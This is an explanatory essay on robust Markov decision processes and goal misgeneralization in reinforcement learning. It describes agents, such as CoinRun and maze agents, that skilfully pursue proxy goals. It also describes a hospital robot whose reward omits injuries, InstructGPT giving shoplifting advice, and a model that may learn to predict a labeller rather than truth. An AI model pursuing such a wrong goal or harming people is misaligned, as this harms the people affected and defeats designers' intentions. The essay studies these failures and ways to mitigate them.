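# Pessimism about dynamics and pessimism about rewards and goals in AI safety

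## Transitions, rewards and planning for the worst case

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. When an agent meets a situation unlike those it trained on, it can fail by being wrong about what its actions will do, or by predicting their effects correctly but pursuing something its designers never wanted.

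An old way to handle uncertainty is to plan for the worst case, by listing the ways things might be and picking the plan that does best under the least favourable of them. An agent can be pessimistic about dynamics (how the world responds to its actions), about rewards (what it should be trying to achieve), or about both. Researchers use the word "robust" for all of these, but a plan that is robust to uncertainty about dynamics may still pursue the wrong goal.

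### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, to recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. A search that starts on a high charge leaves it high with some probability and low otherwise, and a search on a low charge may run the battery flat. A reward function scores each step, with 1 for every can and −3 whenever somebody has to rescue the robot. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

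A policy is a rule for acting. For each state it gives an action, or a set of odds over several actions. To compare policies, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses the expected discounted return, which is

$$V(\pi; P, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^{2} R_2 + \cdots\right], \qquad R_t = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here π is the policy, P the transition probabilities and r the reward function, while s, a and R with a subscript t are the state, the action and the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and it shrinks rewards that arrive later: with γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35. The sum inside the brackets is the return. It varies from run to run because the transitions are random, so planners rank policies by its average, or value, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for that averaging.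 (Grand-Clément's own notation leaves r off the left-hand side, because those notes mostly treat the reward as known. It appears here because the reward can be in doubt too.)

The textbook chapter uses "dynamics" for a single function that gives the joint probability of the next state and the next reward. The literature on robust planning usually separates the two and uses "dynamics" only for the transitions. That usage is more helpful here because evidence about P and evidence about r come from different places. A can-collecting robot can count how often a search drains its battery, but somebody has to decide whether the penalty for a rescue should be 3 or 30. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) argue that transitions produce data, whereas nobody can observe a reward function directly outside some very specific settings. They call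 its supposed observability "a convenient fiction".

### What goes into an uncertainty set

A planner that doubts its model can replace the single pair (P, r) with an uncertainty set, the collection of models it treats as possible. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, build the set as a product,

$$\mathcal{U} = \mathcal{P} \times \mathcal{R}$$

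where 𝒫 holds the candidate transition probabilities and ℛ the candidate reward functions. Shrink ℛ to one member and only the dynamics remain in doubt. This is the case that Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, have in mind when they define a robust MDP as one whose transition probabilities lie somewhere in a set. Shrink 𝒫 to one member instead and the result is a reward-robust MDP, with known dynamics and an uncertain reward. Shrink both and ordinary planning comes back.

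The set of possible MDPs need not be a product of separate sets of transitions and rewards. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite list of complete MDPs, which may differ in their transitions, rewards and starting states. Such a list can include a slippery floor only in MDPs where speed doesn't matter. A product would also include the worst floor combined with the worst reward, whether or not anyone believes in that combination, so it tends to produce more cautious plans.

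Either way, an uncertainty set doesn't assign probabilities to the models in it, so a far-fetched model counts as much in the worst case as a likely one.

### Maximin and minimax regret

For a planner choosing an action given a set of possible models, Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, starts with the one rule that nearly everybody accepts, which is to discard any action if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. Manski finds "no clearly best way" to choose among the remaining actions, and sets out three criteria that have drawn the most attention.

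The planner can put probabilities on the models and maximize the average value. It can maximize the worst value, which is the maximin criterion:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal{U}} V(\pi; P, r)$$

Derman and colleagues describe this as a game in which the agent picks its actions and "Nature" answers with the most hostile model in the set. The remaining criterion looks at regret, the gap between what a policy earns under some model and the most that any policy could have earned under that same model. Minimax regret makes the largest such gap as small as possible:

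$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{(P,r)\in\mathcal{U}} \left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; P, r) - V(\pi; P, r)\right]$$

All three decision criteria are older than reinforcement learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces averaging with equal weights to Laplace, maximin to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage. Regan and Boutilier remark, however, that Savage suggested the regret criterion without endorsing it.

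Regan and Boutilier prefer regret for uncertain rewards because maximin plans against the worst possible reward function even when no policy could do well under it. Regret penalizes a policy under a given reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function. Dennis and colleagues found the same problem with maximin in mazes. An opponent that designs mazes to minimize an agent's return can wall off the goal. Every policy then scores zero, so the agent learns nothing from the maze, and its regret is also zero. Using regret takes extra computation because the planner must compare each policy with the best achievable value for each model. Lutz and colleagues proved that finding even one minimax-regret policy for a finite list of MDPs is NP-hard when the policy may neither randomize nor use memory, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

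### Leaving the training distribution

Much reinforcement learning research tests an agent on exactly the environment it trained on, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Studying how agents cope with new situations requires a collection of environments. A level is one fully specified environment, such as a single maze layout with its objects in place, and a training distribution specifies how often each level appears in training. Kirk and colleagues distinguish generalization to new levels from the training distribution from generalization to levels from a different distribution. Procgen, a suite of video games that generates levels from random seeds, is usually used to test the first kind. An agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full distribution from which they were drawn, so most of the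 test levels are new to it. The second kind involves a distribution shift, a change in the distribution between training and testing, as when a robot leaves its simulator for a real building.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a small shift of this kind in the Procgen game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end during training, but was at a random reachable spot in the test levels. The agents still ran and jumped well, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

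Only the starting layout changed there. Gravity, enemies, the effect of the jump button and the reward function, which rewarded collecting coins throughout, all stayed the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) models this sort of shift as a change in the proportions of different levels. Levels in which the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour are rare in training and common afterwards. An agent can therefore do very well in training without having to tell the two goals apart.

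### The coin and the call

A simplified version of the coin problem shows what each kind of pessimism would do. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Now it is somewhere else, off the route to the end, and a robot must walk to the end, walk to the coin, or call a person. Either walk has an estimated 0.9 probability of success, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95. The robot's designers might have meant the reward function "end", which gives 1 for reaching the end, or "coin", which gives 1 for reaching the coin. Under both, a failed walk gives 0 and calling gives 0.5, because the person will sort things out but doing so takes up their time. Each option is a single step, so discounting doesn't matter.

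| Choice | Value under reward "end" | Value under reward "coin" |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the end | 0.9 (0.8 to 0.95) | 0 |
| Walk to the coin | 0 | 0.9 (0.8 to 0.95) |
| Call a person | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pick one of the walks at random, with even odds | 0.45 (0.4 to 0.475) | 0.45 (0.4 to 0.475) |

Manski's rule about dominated actions eliminates none of the three basic options, since each does better than each of the others under at least one reward. The choice depends on what the planner is uncertain about and the form that uncertainty takes.

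The first planner is pessimistic only about dynamics and holds the reward "end" fixed. Its uncertainty set is the range of success probabilities, and the worst case for walking to the end is 0.8. Calling gives 0.5 and walking to the coin gives 0, so the robot goes to the end. If the designers wanted the coin, the robot gets 0, and better legs would only make it reach the wrong place more reliably.

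A planner might instead treat the reward as uncertain and average over the possibilities. Suppose it gives "end" 90% credence and "coin" 10%, and uses the central success rate of 0.9. Walking to the end is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.09 for the coin and 0.5 for the call, so the robot again goes to the end. This planner calls a person only if its credence in "end" is between about 44% and 56%. The 90% is also questionable, because it can't have come from the rewards the robot received. The coin was at the end in every training level, so both reward functions gave identical scores, and no amount of training data could have favoured one over the other.

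A planner that is pessimistic over both rewards has the robot call a person instead. With the success rate at 0.9, each walk has a worst case of 0, because it scores 0 under one of the two rewards. Choosing between the walks at random guarantees 0.45, and calling guarantees 0.5. Adding pessimism about the dynamics lowers the guarantee for the random choice to 0.4 and doesn't change the one for calling. Minimax regret also selects calling in this case, because calling falls short of the best option by at most 0.4, the random choice by at most 0.45, and a committed walk by as much as 0.9.

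If the designers did want the end, the robot's caution loses 0.4 for no benefit. It would lose the same amount even if "coin" were a one-in-a-thousand possibility, as long as "coin" stayed in the set. The result also depends heavily on how much reward the robot gets for calling the person. If calling earned 0.4, the maximin robot would pick a walk at random, which is odd behavior under either reward.

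Maximin and minimax regret can also lead to different choices. If reward "end" is again held fixed and the chance of a successful walk ranges from 0.4 to 0.95, maximin selects the call, whose worst case is 0.5 against 0.4 for the walk. If the robot must commit to one option, minimax regret selects the walk to the end, which can fall short of the better option by at most 0.1, while the call can fall short by 0.45. The maximin robot asks for help only because it might fall on the way, not because of the coin, so it would stop calling if someone fixed the floor.

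All of these planners are given a written set of candidate rewards, an advantage that a trained agent may lack. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave a CoinRun agent something like the option to call. The agent had trained on levels with the coin at the end. On levels where the coin had moved, it could let a second agent, trained on such levels, choose individual actions. One group of methods requested help whenever the first agent seemed uncertain about which action to take. These methods always did better than no help, but requesting help at random moments did significantly better still. Under the uncertainty-based methods, the agent mostly asked for help after reaching the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin. Further tests suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. Such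 an agent may be very uncertain about its next jump without having any doubt about its goal, which makes it a poor starting point for the reward pessimism that led the robot to call.

So which of these hedges, if any, helps an agent whose goal, and not its competence, has generalized wrongly?

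## Pessimism about dynamics: robust Markov decision processes

A planner that estimates transition probabilities from past records usually treats the estimates as exact. If a robot has slipped once in fifty trips down a ramp, its plan assumes a 2% chance of slipping on each later trip. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) instead give the planner a set of possible transition probabilities. The reward function stays fixed, so the planner applies the maximin criterion only to the dynamics.

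The idea goes back at least to 1973, but these two works made it practical. They showed that a planner could build the set from data and still solve the problem with a small change to a standard method.

### The robust Bellman equation

Planning over many steps is hard because each action affects what the agent can do later. The standard method, dynamic programming, gives every state s a value v(s), the best expected return the agent can get from there onward. A Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. In the robust version,

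$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from the next state s′. The sum averages this term over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities p. The set 𝒫(s,a) contains every distribution over next states that the planner considers possible after action a in state s, and the minimum picks the one with the lowest average. The maximum then picks the action whose lowest average is highest.

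This reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation if we remove the minimum and use a single p for each state and action. The minimum makes pessimism build up over time because the v(s′) inside the bracket is itself a worst-case value, so the planner assumes bad transitions now and at every later step.

To solve the equation, the planner starts from any guess at v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the result as its next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the one solution. The minimum in the equation is the move of the hostile "Nature" in the maximin game, and this player is often called the adversary. Imagining an adversary helps in working out how the equation behaves, even if no such opponent exists.

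### A robot with two corridors

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. A long, empty corridor earns it a reward of 1 per trip and always leaves it ready for the next one. A short, busy corridor earns 2, because the robot can deliver twice as much in the same time, but there it may get jammed or injure somebody. If it gets jammed, it earns nothing for one step and is then ready again. An injury carries a penalty of 10, but the robot goes straight on to its next trip with the same options and the same odds as before. The three states are "ready", "jammed" and "injury", and the discount factor is 0.9.

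The planner estimates from past trips that the busy corridor has a 5% chance of jamming and a 1% chance of injury. Its uncertainty set includes every pair of values for these two chances that adds up to at most 20%.

An ordinary planner uses the estimates. Write v for the value of being ready. The value after an injury is also v, because the robot has already paid the penalty, and the value of being jammed is 0.9v. If the robot always takes the busy corridor, then

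$$v = 2 - 0.01 \times 10 + 0.9\,(0.95\,v + 0.05 \times 0.9\,v)$$

which gives v ≈ 18.2. Always taking the long corridor gives v = 1 + 0.9v, or 10. The ordinary robot takes the busy corridor.

The value v = 10 solves the robust planner's equation. With this value, the long corridor is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. In the busy corridor, the adversary can divide a probability of 20% between jams and injuries. Putting it all on jams makes the corridor worth 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9) = 10.82, putting it all on injuries makes it worth 2 − 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and any other split falls in between. The worst case is therefore 9, so the robust robot takes the long corridor.

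If the chance of injury on each trip really is 20%, the ordinary robot earns nothing on average, because the penalties for injuries cancel the rewards for deliveries. The robust robot injures nobody and earns 10. If the estimates were right, the robust robot gives up 8.2, nearly half of what it could have earned.

The loss from robust planning can be smaller. Iyengar tested it on randomly generated problems in which the agent must decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. With uncertainty sets built for 95% confidence, the robust policies lost about 15% when the estimated probabilities were correct. In the worst case, their value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policies. Iyengar suggests that the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states.

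### The adversary works against the agent's own reward

If we remove only the injury penalty, the corridors, the estimates and the uncertainty set stay the same. The set still includes the possibility that one trip in five injures somebody.

With the penalty gone, an injury makes no difference to the robot's return. A jam still costs it a step. The adversary therefore spends the whole 20% on jams and none on injuries, and the value of always taking the busy corridor becomes

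$$v = 2 + 0.9\,(0.8\,v + 0.2 \times 0.9\,v)$$

or about 16.9. That beats the long corridor's 10, so the robust robot now takes the busy corridor. In the worst case for which it has prepared, nobody gets hurt.

| Reward function | Planner | Transitions assumed in the busy corridor | Value of always taking the busy corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury costs 10 | Ordinary | 5% jam, 1% injury | 18.2 | Busy |
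| Injury costs 10 | Robust | 20% injury | 0 | Long |
| Injury costs nothing | Ordinary | 5% jam, 1% injury | 19.1 | Busy |
| Injury costs nothing | Robust | 20% jam, no injury | 16.9 | Busy |

Even if we widen the set as far as possible, so that the busy corridor might jam the robot on every trip, the corridor's worst-case value is still about 10.5. So no amount of pessimism about the dynamics will make this robot take the long way round, though a penalty in the reward function would.

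Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed policy, the adversary solves its own Markov decision process. Its states are the agent's states, its actions are the transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, and its reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward. An event can therefore be part of the worst case only if it lowers the agent's immediate reward or leads to states from which the agent expects less reward.

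A robust planner may still avoid a harm that its reward function ignores, if the harm comes with something the function penalizes. If every injury closed the corridor for an hour, the robot would avoid people to save time. But a harm can just as easily increase the reward. If pushing past people made the robot faster, the worst case would be a corridor in which it never touched anyone. Representing doubt about the penalty itself requires a set of reward functions, as in the reward-robust MDPs that *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) connects with regularization.

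### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes its minimum separately for every state and action. This is valid only if the adversary's choice in one place doesn't limit its choices anywhere else, a property known as rectangularity. In symbols, the full uncertainty set is a product of the smaller ones:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}(s,a)$$

The name fits because in a rectangle any allowed width can go with any allowed height.

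Rectangularity makes the problem tractable by breaking one search for the worst dynamics into many small ones, each over a single distribution of next states. For the kinds of sets statisticians build from data, each small search reduces to finding one number. Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". But in Iyengar's tests, which used unoptimized code, solving the robust problem by repeated passes took about twice as long as solving the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

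Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once.

A rectangular set makes the agent more cautious because, like the product of transitions and rewards, it may contain combinations that nobody believes in. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent is at a junction with two doors. One door leads to a room worth 1 and the other to a room worth nothing, and the agent returns to the junction from either room. The agent doesn't know which door is which, but the rooms never move. An agent with a memory can try a door at random, see what is behind it, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees an expected return of 4.29.

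If the adversary may swap the rooms between visits, the agent learns nothing from its first try, and its best policy is to toss a coin every time, for a return of 2.37. Under full rectangularity the adversary chooses separately for each door, so it can put the worthless room behind both, and the guarantee drops to 0. The product set includes this case even though the planner knew from the start that one door was good.

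Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each of them blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix. But with a rectangular set, the adversary can choose a different mix for each announcement. It can choose no blue balls for the first, which makes green as likely as possible, and 60 blue balls for the second, which makes red as unlikely as possible. The chance of red then drops to 1/9.

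How much this matters depends on the application. Iyengar thinks the assumption may suit a road network, where conditions can change before a driver returns to the same junction, but not a fast data network, where the same unknown delays persist over many visits. The extra caution also applies only to the reward the agent already has. In the hospital, rectangularity might lead the robot to expect more jams than any real corridor could produce, but the robot would still ignore injuries if its reward didn't penalize them.

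### Dynamics known roughly everywhere

So far the uncertainty sets have simply been given. Iyengar builds them by counting. If the records show n uses of action a in state s, let p̂ be the observed frequencies of the next states. The set is then

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \left\{\, p : D(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) \le \frac{F^{-1}(\omega)}{2n} \right\}$$

Here D is relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, ω is the confidence level (for example, 0.95), and F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of states minus one. The limit on the right shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the set tightens around the observed frequencies as more data are collected.

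Grand-Clément's 2026 notes give a guarantee for sets built from data. If the set contains the true transitions with probability at least 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy earns no less than its computed worst-case value. This holds because, when the true transitions are in the set, the policy's return under them can't be lower than its return under the worst transitions in the set. The guarantee applies to the return under the reward function that the planner used, and it assumes that the true dynamics stay fixed.

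Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that robust methods need more knowledge than an agent could safely collect. The methods assume that the transition dynamics are approximately known everywhere. Cohen and Hutter argue that this requires exploration, including a visit to every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

This is too strong mathematically, because the sets don't have to be equally tight everywhere. Iyengar's limit depends on the count for each state and action, and the sets that Grand-Clément describes as typical in applications allow a different radius for each state. Where there are no data, the planner can let the set contain every distribution over the next states, and the guarantee still holds.

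The objection does matter in practice, though. Suppose the hospital robot again has its injury penalty but has no records for the busy corridor. In the worst case, using that corridor is certain to cause an injury, so the robot takes the long one. This is safe, but it produces no data about the busy corridor, so the uncertainty set never shrinks and the robot keeps taking the long corridor. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

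The robot could learn from somebody else's trips, but then the shape of the set matters. Suppose the records cover 100 trips down the busy corridor, with no jams or injuries. The observed frequency of injury is 0, and relative entropy as Iyengar uses it is infinite for any p that gives a positive probability to something with an observed frequency of 0. So at any confidence level, the set contains only distributions that give injury zero probability. The set could allow for injuries only if the records included one, which is very close to what Cohen and Hutter complain about.

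Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a set that measures the departure in the other direction, as D(p̂‖p), which allows for events that have never happened. With the same limit and 95% confidence, 100 uneventful trips leave a possible injury rate of up to about 3%. The robust robot would accept the busy corridor once the possible rate fell below 10%, which takes 29 uneventful trips. It wouldn't make those trips itself, but records from human porters might be enough if people and robots bump into others about equally often.

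So with the right kind of set, a robust planner can guard against a failure it has never seen, but only if that failure is in its list of states, because every distribution in these sets is over that list. Cohen and Hutter think that advanced agents will have to deal with kinds of failure that nobody has listed. Even a listed failure affects the plan only through the reward function, so before the hospital robot can plan around injuries, somebody has to include "injury" among the states and decide how much it lowers the reward.

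## Goal misgeneralization: capable behaviour in pursuit of the wrong goal

The hospital robot ignored injuries because its designers left them out of its reward. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin even though their designers had not made that mistake. The intended goal was to reach the coin, but the agents acted on a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training and to different behaviour in some new situations. A definition of goal misgeneralization has to exclude cases where an agent misses the coin because it falls into a pit or because somebody rewarded the wrong thing.

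### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function. "Appears" needs a test, and they take one from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). A device, in this scheme, is a system that an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that the observer describes by the function it optimizes. The observer watches a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and works out how probable it was under each description:

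$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here η_agt(R) is the observer's prior probability for the reward function R, and η_dev(d) is the observer's prior probability for the rule d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the test environment, it earns low reward and produces trajectories for which p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

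Suppose a mouse starts from many different places and always walks straight to the top-right corner. All of these walks are likely if the mouse's goal is to reach that corner. Most simple rules about what to do when facing a wall or an empty square would send the mouse somewhere else.

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on scripted walks in a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

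| Scripted behaviour | Agent, −log p | Device, −log p | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it hits a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classifies as agents both the mouse that walks to the goal's old position and the mouse that finds the goal anywhere. Only the first mouse's low reward distinguishes them. Since the researchers scripted the walks, the result mainly confirms that the calculation gives sensible answers. They admit that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun and the other games, they inferred the agents' goals from their behaviour.

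### An invisible coin

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the system must have been able to achieve the intended goal. The paper defines a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a changed prompt or brief extra training, gets it to do the task well there. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the matching task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. This definition covers any learning system, not just those trained by reinforcement learning.

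One of the agents they studied had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around obstacles and incurred repeated penalties, although it could observe them. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is capability misgeneralization, in which an agent acts incompetently in a new situation. Getting stuck also did less harm, because an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero in this environment, while the agent that followed the wrong bot scored far worse than a random policy.

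The two definitions usually agree, but not always. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on levels where the coin was invisible but still gave a reward when touched. The agent got almost exactly as much reward as it had when the coin was visible but in an unfamiliar place, presumably by bumping into coins on its way.

Under the agent-and-device definition, both cases are goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and "reach the right-hand end" explains the behaviour equally well whether or not the agent can see the coin. Under the definition with the added requirement, the case with the invisible coin is a capability failure, because no quick tuning would make the agent head for something it can't see, short of making it search the whole level.

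Even the case with a visible coin is ambiguous. If an agent has no internal representation of the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suspected of theirs, tuning would have to teach it to notice coins as well as go to them, and it is unclear whether that counts as "quick". Shah and colleagues do classify CoinRun as goal misgeneralization, but they call their definition of capability provisional.

The added requirement is vague, but it seems worth keeping because it helps in choosing a remedy. If the agent can't see the coin, it needs a better camera, and being uncertain about its goal won't help it find the coin.

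### Why the reward can be correct throughout

A reward function scores every possible situation, but training uses only the scores for situations that come up. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this precise. Let U be the training reward, Ũ some other reward, and 𝒮 the set of training distributions. Training is ambiguous between the two if they have the same optimal policies on every distribution σ in 𝒮:

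$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[\tilde{U}] \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" meet this condition when the coin is always at the end. An agent could act optimally for U on the training distributions and for Ũ everywhere else. Its training record would be perfect, so a training method that accepts any agent with a perfect record may produce it. Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect for any two goals that diverge badly outside training. Correct feedback doesn't prevent this, because it only covers situations in which the goals agree.

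One example is a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. The model may learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Only code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice would reveal which it had learned.

The lemma shows only that the failure is possible. Real training methods favour some goals over others, and they might favour the intended one. The accompanying definition of goal misgeneralization is also strict, requiring an agent to be optimal for the right goal in training and for a wrong one afterwards. Few trained networks would satisfy it exactly.

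Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by how the agent scores on its training reward. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly, while an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly despite behaving in an unintended way. The hospital robot whose reward had no injury penalty is a case of misspecification, since it was doing very well by its own reward.

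A model's behaviour doesn't always show whether it learned the wrong goal or was trained on the wrong reward. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the goal "be informative" because its training contained few harmful questions. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the reward was at fault.

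### Two conditions for the failure

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since agents otherwise tend to memorize action sequences that fail in new levels. Second, there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Any goal that explains a successful agent's behaviour in training must correlate with the training reward, or the agent wouldn't have succeeded.

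Both conditions are easy to meet, but meeting them doesn't guarantee the failure. Whether it occurs depends largely on what is easiest to learn with a given network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn when they rely on simpler features, or when they yield reward more often than the intended goal does.

Their keys-and-chests game has this common kind of proxy. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was most of the task. The test levels reversed this ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

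An agent can also learn a proxy that matches the intended goal imperfectly in training. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, apples add to the reward, monsters subtract from it, and shields destroy monsters. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training had rewarded it for every apple and never for a shield, but this evidence against the proxy was too weak to change its behaviour. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

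### Coins, cheese and coloured lines

The CoinRun agents easily met the first condition, since they trained on 100,000 different levels. Langosco and colleagues then weakened the second condition by training further agents with the coin at a random spot in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues found something similar with a different training algorithm. An agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

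A distinguishing level is one in which pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal. These results suggest that a few such levels can substantially reduce goal misgeneralization, at least when the designers know which feature to vary. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy still earns close to the optimal average training reward.

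Agents in mazes also learned to rely on the reward's position. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

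*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at one of these networks, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. Three measures of distance, including how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close, so it is too simple to describe its goal as reaching the corner.

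In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). They concluded that it had generalized by colour rather than shape.

The behaviour has replicated better than that explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture to the size the original agent saw made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore come from an agent that couldn't see the line, the same problem as with the invisible coin. They then trained over 1,000 agents in simplified mazes without this difference, and most still preferred the yellow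 gem to a red line.

When a green line replaced the red one, however, many agents chose the line. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. In the green channel, a green line looks the same as a yellow one, while a red line on a black background is invisible. The channel an agent relied on could change with the random seed, the number that sets its initial weights and selects its training levels. Two runs of the same procedure could therefore produce equally skilled agents with different goals, and nobody could have told them apart by their training scores.

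In a much broader study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes, many on one object and then another. They then tested every agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, the reverse of the yellow gem result. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. A single model with 57 fitted parameters predicted the agents' preferences from their training histories fairly well. But Brown and Young used one network design and one seed per agent, so they can't tell how much of the remaining variation is due to chance.

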